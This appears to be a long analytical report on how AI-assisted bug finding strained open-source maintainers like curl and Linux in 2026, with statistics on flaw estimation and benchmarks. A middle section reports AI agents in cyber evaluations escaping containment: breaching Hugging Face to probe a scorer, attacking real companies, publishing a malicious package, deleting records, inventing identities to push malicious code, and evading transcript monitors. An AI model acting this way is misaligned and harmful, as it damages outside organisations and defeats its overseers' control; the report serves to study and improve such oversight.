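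Submissions to curl fell sharply after the bounty ended, then began rising in March and reached about twice the 2025 rate. The new reports were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmed share at 15–16%, as high as before the invented reports began. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing for money, but models also improved over the same period, and the two causes can't be separated using curl's figures. HackerOne's data suggest that money was not the whole problem, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful rise in reports over the previous year.

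Accurate reports can take more work than false ones. A maintainer can close a false report after disproving it, but a real bug needs a patch and a test, and a vulnerability also needs an advisory. In 2025 curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day. At seven reports a week, the confirmation rates Stenberg has given this year imply about one vulnerability, three ordinary bugs and three reports that are neither.

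The number of vulnerabilities in each release has grown too.

| Curl release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | Late April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 18 pending by 12 June |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 22 |

Stenberg (2026) noted in April that the eight vulnerabilities in that month's release were the most in one release since an audit in 2016. He expected nearly 50 for the whole year, but these four releases alone bring the total to about 58. The June figure comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and the September figure from Stenberg (2026), in *25 years on Apple computers*. September's lower number is not good evidence that vulnerabilities were running out, because curl had refused all vulnerability reports in July.

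The increase in danger was smaller than the increase in numbers. Until Tong's report, curl had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023.

### The Linux kernel and other projects

The Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), said this rose to about ten a week over the following year, with worthless AI-written reports accounting for the increase. Since the start of 2026 the list has received five to ten a day. Most are now correct, and the team has had to bring in more maintainers.

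Different people also began to report the same bug, which Tarreau says had never happened before and now happens daily. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

Tarreau (2026) proposed new instructions that would send most reports straight to the developers responsible for the affected code. The security team would mainly help new reporters and check that messages to small groups did not get lost. This would save the security team from reading every report, but a developer would still have to fix each bug.

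Linux kernel developers are fixing far more vulnerabilities than before. They fixed around 500 per release for several years, up to version 6.19, then roughly 1,200 in version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 in 7.2, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026). Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that most are low priority and often affect old or obscure drivers. Because the figures count fixes, they show that a large project with many paid developers can increase its output about fourfold, but not how many reported flaws are still waiting to be fixed.

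Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon whether they had seen the same rise in reports as curl. People from 27 projects, including Python, Django, git and Wireshark, said they had. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers with a problem were more likely to answer. But one of the projects was Ruby, whose bounty programme had seen no meaningful rise a few months earlier, so the change had probably spread beyond curl by April. Smaller projects have fewer people to handle the extra reports.

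Bug bounties were designed when finding flaws was the hard part. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund supported by software companies that paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on 27 March. HackerOne said AI-assisted research had changed the balance between discovering flaws and fixing them. The fund had spent 80% of its rewards on discoveries and 20% on fixes. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. If a fifth of $1.5 million went on fixes, the fund spent a little over $20,000 a year on them across all the projects it covered.

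The pause also ended the bounty for Node.js, software that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Node.js is a volunteer project with no budget to pay rewards itself. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. This presumably applied to only some of Google's programmes, because it still runs bounties.

### Which remedies have worked?

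Stenberg wants companies that use curl in their products to pay for support contracts, so that the project can hire more developers. The July pause was an unplanned test of whether they would. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports from the public that month, but customers with contracts still received full service, as Stenberg (2026) had promised in *curl summer of bliss*. No new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected curl's developers to fix anything serious for free, a reasonable guess given the project's history.

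Money to hire developers would not help immediately, because new developers have to learn the code before they can judge a subtle flaw in it. The Linux Foundation's Akrites project plans a shared security team, which could help small projects sooner if its members can work on several projects at once.

The pause helped curl's maintainers. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that they felt relief within days and returned to reviewing features and improving documentation. Officials in the CVE programme had warned curl that the programme's rules require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case arose. Curl received only seven reports in the first week of August and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, so the backlog Stenberg had feared did not appear. Three other projects, libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint,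 also decided to pause.

A pause gives attackers an extra month to use anything they find. Stenberg would be surprised if any had done so, but he admits he doesn't know yet. Curl's users were lucky that Tong reported the use-after-free in September, because a researcher who found it on 1 July would have had to wait 33 days to submit it.

Other limits on submissions depend on who is reporting. Node.js now requires a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the accuracy of a person's past reports, according to a notice listed beside Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. This should reduce careless reports, but it could also exclude newcomers. Most reports to curl come from people submitting to the project for the first time, some of whom find real vulnerabilities.

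Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. More than 90% of recent submissions were rated below "high". The policy lets attackers see unfixed flaws, which Stenberg regrets but considers tolerable because the flaws are not terrible. Each flaw alone probably isn't, but Mythos Preview gained control of Linux machines by combining several flaws, so a low rating doesn't guarantee that a flaw is useless to an attacker.

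Suggested patches save some work. Torvalds has asked people who find bugs with AI to understand the problem and send a patch too. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, already does this with a bug-finding computer he calls "Clanker T1000", according to Tom's Hardware. But curl's developers had to write most of the fixes for the OSS Scanner's findings themselves. When Stenberg described the results, they had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems and hadn't yet looked at 23 other bugs in the same batch.

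Google's CodeMender uses Gemini models to repair flaws automatically. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* presents it, alongside Big Sleep, as proof that AI can help defenders, but does not give the number of patches CodeMender has written or the share that developers accepted. The two tools have had success with Chrome, but Google owns Chrome and employs the people who review its code. A volunteer maintainer who receives an automatic patch from outside the project still has to check that it fixes the whole problem and breaks nothing else.

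Early access lets defenders use a strong model before attackers can. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, and in June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl in cooperation with OpenAI. The engineer reported 22 issues, and by 12 June curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability. These searches improve the software, but they also add to the reports maintainers have to handle, so early access helps a project much less if it can't fix the bugs it already knows about.

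Maintainers' head start is also temporary. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict access to their own models, but they can't control who uses GLM-5.3.

### Do defenders or attackers gain more?

Optimists think old software contains a limited number of flaws and that defenders can remove most of them before attackers find them. Defenders know their own code, can run a model on every change before release, and remove a flaw for everyone when they fix it. A well-staffed team can work quickly, as Mozilla did when it made 423 security fixes in a single month. Stenberg mentions a suggestion that discoveries from AI searches may level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing.

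He also points out that developers keep adding flaws when they fix bugs and write new features. Neither curl nor the kernel shows any sign of levelling off yet. Even if the stock of flaws is shrinking, defenders have to find all those that remain, because an attacker may need only one.

The main worry about the queue is rediscovery, where an attacker finds a flaw while its maintainer is still working on it. The kernel's new documentation says that bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Attackers can use the same tools, so they may find the same bugs. Keeping a report private would then protect users much less than it once did.

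The longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely attackers are to find it. Suppose they have a constant 2% chance per month of finding any given unfixed flaw. Out of 1,000 such flaws, they would find about 20 in one month and about 114 in six. AI could raise the monthly chance and also delay fixes by increasing the number of reports maintainers receive. The 2% is only an illustration. The real rate is hard to measure because attackers don't disclose the flaws they find, unlike researchers, whose duplicate reports can be counted.

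Frequent duplicate reports also suggest that maintainers can fix the bugs before attackers find them, because they suggest that the number of findable flaws is limited. Suppose two researchers search a program independently and each find 50 flaws. If 25 are the same, each researcher has found about half of the flaws that such a search can find, so there are about 100 in total (50 × 50 ÷ 25). If only five are the same, there are about 500. In the first case, fixing the 75 distinct flaws they reported would remove most of what an attacker with a similar tool could find.

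This method underestimates the total if both researchers use similar models, which tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. A better model could then find a new set of flaws. Tarreau and Torvalds don't say what share of kernel reports are duplicates, so we can't tell from their accounts how many more flaws current models could find.

Patches create another risk because attackers can learn from them. Stenberg says that as soon as curl announces a set of fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" checks them for omissions and similar mistakes elsewhere. Those researchers report what they find, but an attacker using the same method would not. Anand wrote an exploit for React in half an hour, which shows how quickly a skilled person can now turn a patch into an attack.

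Prompt updates can protect users from exploits for the old flaw. A browser that updates itself gets this protection quickly, but a router or printer stays exposed if its manufacturer rarely issues updates, as does a company that tests every patch for weeks before installing it. According to Elektrine's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, Tarreau expects that makers who release software and then disappear will have to start maintaining it properly. That would help, but devices already in use may never benefit.

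### What have attackers done so far?

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The rise from 78 to 90 could be chance, and the total stayed within the range of the previous four years. AI had therefore not caused a visible wave of zero-day attacks by the end of 2025.

That is only limited comfort, because the count ends before Anthropic announced the 500 flaws found with Opus 4.6, and well before Mythos Preview. It includes only detected attacks, and it leaves out attacks that began after a patch was available, where writing exploits quickly would help attackers most. Charrier and colleagues did see Chinese espionage groups taking less time to move from a flaw's publication to its widespread use.

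Attackers' targets suggest that defenders may be looking in the wrong places. Nearly half of the 90 zero-days were in business software and equipment, including 21 in security and networking products. Many such products are closed-source, so outsiders searching open-source code will find only the flaws in open-source components these products use. Memory errors, the main target of the published AI searches, made up only about 35% of the total. Browsers, which have received much of the laboratories' attention, accounted for less than 10%. Google's analysts think the browser share is low partly because browser defences are working, but they also suspect that attackers have become better at hiding.

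On 11 May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminal groups planned to use it against many victims at once, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor login in a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. It worked only if the attacker had a valid username and password. But criminals often steal passwords, and two-factor login is meant to stop them from logging in with those passwords.

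Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The script had long explanatory comments, an invented CVSS score and a tidy, textbook layout. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error, an exception in the code that contradicted the two-factor rule, and that models are better than fuzzers at finding such contradictions. That makes discovery by AI plausible, although people can find these errors too.

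Google reported the flaw to the tool's developer, who issued a patch, and Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered them. Had they been more careful, the patch might have come too late.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, believes that for every zero-day investigators can trace to AI, there are probably many more like it, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*. He may well be right, because a more careful attacker would have deleted the comments and the invented score. But this is still a guess, and one known case can't show how common these exploits are.

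Google has clearer evidence that attackers are using AI on published flaws. It observed APT45, a North Korean military group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. Maintainers may already have fixed these flaws, and whether an attack succeeds then depends on whether users have installed the patch.

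## What happened when cyber tests reached outside systems?

Some of the AI-driven intrusions of 2026 came from the laboratories' own tests. On several occasions, agents told to attack practice targets also attacked real organisations. The models' usual cyber safeguards were off, as they are in most tests of skill, so the main protection for people outside the test was the test environment keeping the agents contained.

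### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used previously unknown flaws in the company's research infrastructure to get online, shared what they learned, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

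The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged a week after its first statement that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other online services. Later in July, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

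Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. OpenAI linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. After the agents' traffic caused an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board.

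Hugging Face's investigation also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

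OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

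Without the check that ExploitGym's published rules require, OpenAI's version could have counted cheating as success. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the laboratory says which scorer it used, though this doesn't show that any particular published score is wrong.

METR took no payment for the work, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it notes otherwise in its report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident or the activity in May, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

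### The tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which resulted in break-ins at three organisations. All six used capture-the-flag exercises built by the testing company Irregular. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

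In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business records. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry that most Python programmers use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

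Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, and US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

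The search also missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had treated real systems as part of a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model also kept attacking in most restarts of its run, so its original decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July,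 may have been luck.

Other companies' models had the same problem in Irregular's tests. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that one of Irregular's fictional targets had the same name as a real website. Meta confirmed its own incident involving Irregular that week, according to The Record. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta's model had also compromised an outside organisation.

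Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the later disclosures all concern the same issue that one of its customers made public on 30 July. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data. Irregular had checked the name it invented for the company but missed a little-known website that used it.

One badly chosen name can explain why several laboratories' models attacked the same website, but not every incident, because Anthropic's first three arose in three different scenarios. Those scenarios shared an open internet connection. Irregular points out that the website lacked several common protections, so breaking into it is weak evidence of a model's skill. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved zero-days, is much stronger evidence.

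### UK AISI's test

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Some of that vigilance came from maintainers who already had too many bug reports to handle.

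Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. These figures are therefore not good estimates of how often either model would take such actions.

The overall rate was about one run in 12, compared with about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's original review. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in the tests. UK AISI gave every agent internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

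UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. It stopped all the runs within about an hour and published its account a week later. The table compares the timing of the main cases.

| Test | Activity against outsiders | Tester discovered it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Attack on Hugging Face from 11 July | 19 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
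| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | After 31 August |
| UK AISI's simulated networks | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

In the July discoveries, the testers went public within a week of learning what had happened. Detection was usually the slower part.

### Pauses and new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, and by 31 August it had also resumed those run by outside partners, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks it also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments, where it trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks.

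Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow new rules. Their tests should have no internet access by default, and the partners should check the isolation before every evaluation. They also have to confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model which systems are off limits, and stop any run that goes out of scope. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of telling the model that it has no access, which may be false.

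If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner will decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. UK AISI now requires a positive reason for granting access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements. In August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, and promised to recommend controls to outside testers.

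OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A rule like this might have stopped the tests in June. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done, so this result probably overstates how well the monitor would catch something new.

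### Do newer models stay within the limits?

OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time.

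These percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the two companies' models. Astra also did not repeat its perfect result in every test. UK AISI tested Astra in a simulation of a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that others will install. Gooding reports that Astra attempted such attacks on open-source maintainers.

Simulations like these harm nobody, but they may not show what a model would do to real systems. The newer Claude models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the results to make such predictions.

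### The price of realism

Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it, and a test without it could make a dangerous model look safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, though the company had not agreed to take part. The incident showed that OpenAI's models could find and exploit new flaws in a real company's systems without seeing the source code, something few controlled tests had shown.

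Cutting off internet access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since OpenAI's agents reached outside systems without direct access. It may also lower scores, though no published comparison shows how much web access affected Astra's results.

Difficult tasks create a similar problem. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Removing impossible tasks would probably reduce the pressure to cheat, and testers can do this in capture-the-flag exercises by checking that a solution exists. Anthropic's condition that tasks be solvable cannot apply in the same way to a search for unknown vulnerabilities, because nobody knows in advance whether there is anything to find.

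Leaving the safeguards on would also reduce the risk to outside systems. OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But safeguards would hide some of the model's skill. Monitoring can instead let a model attack the practice target and stop it from attacking anything else.

Real incidents are difficult to distinguish from the legitimate attacks in a test. Irregular says that most existing monitors flag both, and that real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the attack as a simulation.

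## How far can the figures for effort and findings be compared?

Laboratories and their testers report effort in at least five units, and the amount of work in each unit varies, often for reasons they don't publish with the figures.

| Unit | Example | What one unit's worth of work depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 3,526 hours attacking the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex | The testers' skill and access |
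| GPU-hours | More than 700,000 searching for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | The type of processor and the size of the model |
| Tokens | At least 50 million in CAISI's search for new bugs | How much the model has to read and write to make progress |
| Money | Under $20,000 for a thousand runs on OpenBSD | Token prices, and whether the total includes failed runs and staff |
| Elapsed time | 41 hours for Astra's browser exploit | How many copies of the model ran at once |

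Someone who knows the model, the hardware and the prices can convert tokens into GPU-hours or dollars for one test, but that rate will be wrong for the next model. Human hours have no such rate, because an expert and a beginner can get very different results from an hour's work.

The unit used to measure effort can change which model looks better. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent has to find a flaw, prove it and fix it. With $10 to spend on each task, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 19.2%. Opus cost more per token, and more than half of its runs stopped because the money ran out. Without a spending limit, it succeeded on 34.1% in the same 90 minutes. This comparison favours Opus because Gemini still had its $10 limit, but it shows that models may rank differently by time than by cost.

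Costs are also hard to compare when they leave out failed runs. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber cost much less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it assumed the same price per token for both models, so the difference reflects Astra using fewer tokens when it succeeded. A buyer would pay each model's actual price, and would pay for the failed runs too.

### 229 hours and ten hours

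OpenAI's testers spent about 229 hours for each complete universal jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor, while UK AISI needed about ten hours for one. If successes came at random, at a steady rate of one per 229 hours, a team would have about a 4% chance of getting one within ten hours. Luck could explain one such success, but it is unlikely to explain UK AISI's similarly quick successes against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as well.

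Skill is a better explanation, because the 229-hour average includes groups that never succeeded. UK AISI also attacked GPT-5.3-Codex, while OpenAI's testers worked with older models.

The criteria also differed, and neither is clearly stricter. UK AISI's method did not work on every request and could take up to 200 tries, which makes its standard seem easier to meet. But OpenAI notes that the method used only a single user message, so an attacker would not have to steer a long conversation.

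A fair comparison would need each team's time to its first success, on the same system and requests, with the same number of tries.

### What does a search without findings show?

If a team finds flaws at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, its chance of finding none in *H* hours is e^(−*rH*), which falls to 5% when *rH* is about 3. A team that finds nothing in *H* hours can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*H* flaws per hour.

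For 1,000 hours, the limit is 0.003 findings per hour. The true rate could be zero, or high enough that an equally skilled attacker would find three flaws on average in another 1,000 hours.

Similar reasoning works for separate attempts. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges, so its chance of solving such a challenge could still be as high as 35%. (The shortcut would give 3/7, or 43%, because it is inaccurate for so few attempts.)

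The calculation fails if the rate changes during the search. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose fairly steadily, from 13.9% of tasks after 30 minutes to 23.2% after 60 and 34.1% after 90. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 9.6% to 10.6% and then stopped improving. After an hour without success, more time would probably help Opus 4.5 more than Sonnet 4.5. People's rates change too, since a tester may spend weeks learning a system before finding anything.

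The comparison also fails if the hours repeat the same work. Agents that failed a task usually failed again on a second attempt because they made similar mistakes. When Opus 4.5 received a summary of its failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, its overall success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. A thousand hours of nearly identical runs may therefore provide little evidence of what the same model could do with a new approach.

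Even a valid limit applies only to attackers with similar skill, tools and access. Calculating one also requires the number of hours spent, so the four private organisations' failure to find a qualifying jailbreak in Astra doesn't give a limit unless their hours are known.

### Estimating the flaws that remain

When a search does find flaws, its overlap with a second search can help to estimate how many are left, as in the earlier example of duplicate reports. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the first search finds *n*₁ of them, and the second finds *n*₂. If the searches are independent, the first should have found about the same share of the second search's flaws as of all flaws. If *m* flaws appear in both lists, *m*/*n*₂ is therefore about *n*₁/*N*, which gives:

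*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose a first search finds 100 flaws and a second finds 80, with 20 in both. The first search found a quarter of the second's flaws, so it probably found about a quarter of all flaws, which puts the total at about 400 (100 × 80 ÷ 20). Together the searches found 160 distinct flaws, so about 240 remain undiscovered. Chance affects the size of the overlap, so even if the searches are independent, the 95% range for the total is roughly 260 to 520.

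The estimate is too low when both searches miss the same kinds of flaws. Suppose the program also has 600 logic flaws, and both searches test only for crashes. They would still find 100 and 80 flaws with 20 in common, and the formula would still give 400, although the program has 1,000. The estimate is also too low when both searches tend to find the easy flaws, because this increases the overlap. With 40 flaws in common instead of 20, the estimate would fall to 200.

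Other mistakes make the estimated number of flaws too high. If two searches divide the files between them, they will rarely find the same flaw, even when there are few flaws to find. The overlap will also look too small if nobody notices that two reports describe the same flaw.

### Tests where the flaws are known

Researchers can measure the share of flaws that a search misses only if they know how many there are, and nobody knows that for Firefox or Linux. They therefore plant flaws in software or use old versions with flaws that have since become public.

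DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge mostly tested systems on planted flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on challenges built from real open-source projects. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but it is a share of all 63 planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

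These percentages changed after the event only because the organisers revised their count of the flaws they had planted. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, whose system came second, gives 77% found and 61% patched, based on the earlier count of 70. Percentages based on less certain totals need more caution, since even organisers who plant the flaws can miscount them.

The 86% combines the teams' results. The winning system was unavailable for all the challenges based on POI, a Java library in which other teams found seven planted flaws, so it found at most 47 of the 63, or 75%.

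*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed why systems succeeded or failed. Ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions, including 30 of the 40 in C code but only four of the 23 in Java. The organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find, to test patching. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing did not, and Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models for this. But for 15 of the 22, the system had information on which recent changes to examine, so those finds are weaker evidence of skill at searching a whole program.

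Some misses had little to do with the difficulty of the flaw. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the competition, and other systems ran out of disk space or memory on large programs. Two flaws in curl were harder to find because they required cryptographic calculations that the models kept getting wrong. Neither the teams nor the fuzzer found them.

The results also allow a test of the overlap method. Fuzzing found 34 flaws and the teams found 54, with 32 found by both, so the formula gives a total of about 57. That is only one more than the 56 found by the two searches combined, but they had actually missed seven. The teams' systems also used fuzzing, so they missed some of the same flaws as the fuzzer.

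The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Neither count shows what share of these flaws the teams missed, because the total is unknown.

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task, but the tasks included more than finding flaws. The presentation defines a task success as a proof of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, though that money also paid for the patches and for finding the real flaws.

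At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,400 successes. The seven teams could have had at most 1,414 without repeats, even if each had proved, patched and bundled all 63 planted flaws and assessed all 13 sample reports. The average probably includes repeated submissions for the same flaw, unless DARPA calculated it in some other way. One system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

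### Benchmarks of old flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 old flaws from 188 projects. The agent receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and has to write a proof of concept. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% with blocking off, so it can reproduce most of these flaws when told what to look for, but the score doesn't measure how many it would find unaided.

CyberGym-E2E has 920 old flaws and gives the agent less help. In the full test, the agent gets only the project and the tools to build and run it. It must crash the program, then write a patch that stops the crash without breaking the project's existing tests. In a separate patching test, the agent starts with a working proof of concept and a crash report.

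| Model | Patched the known flaw when given the proof | Found and patched any flaw | Found and patched the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Finding the flaw was much harder than fixing it. But GPT-5.4 often found and fixed a different flaw, which also counted as a success, so it had no need to keep looking. Its 22.2% therefore does not mean that it would miss 78% of flaws in a thorough search. These models are also older than GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which would probably do better.

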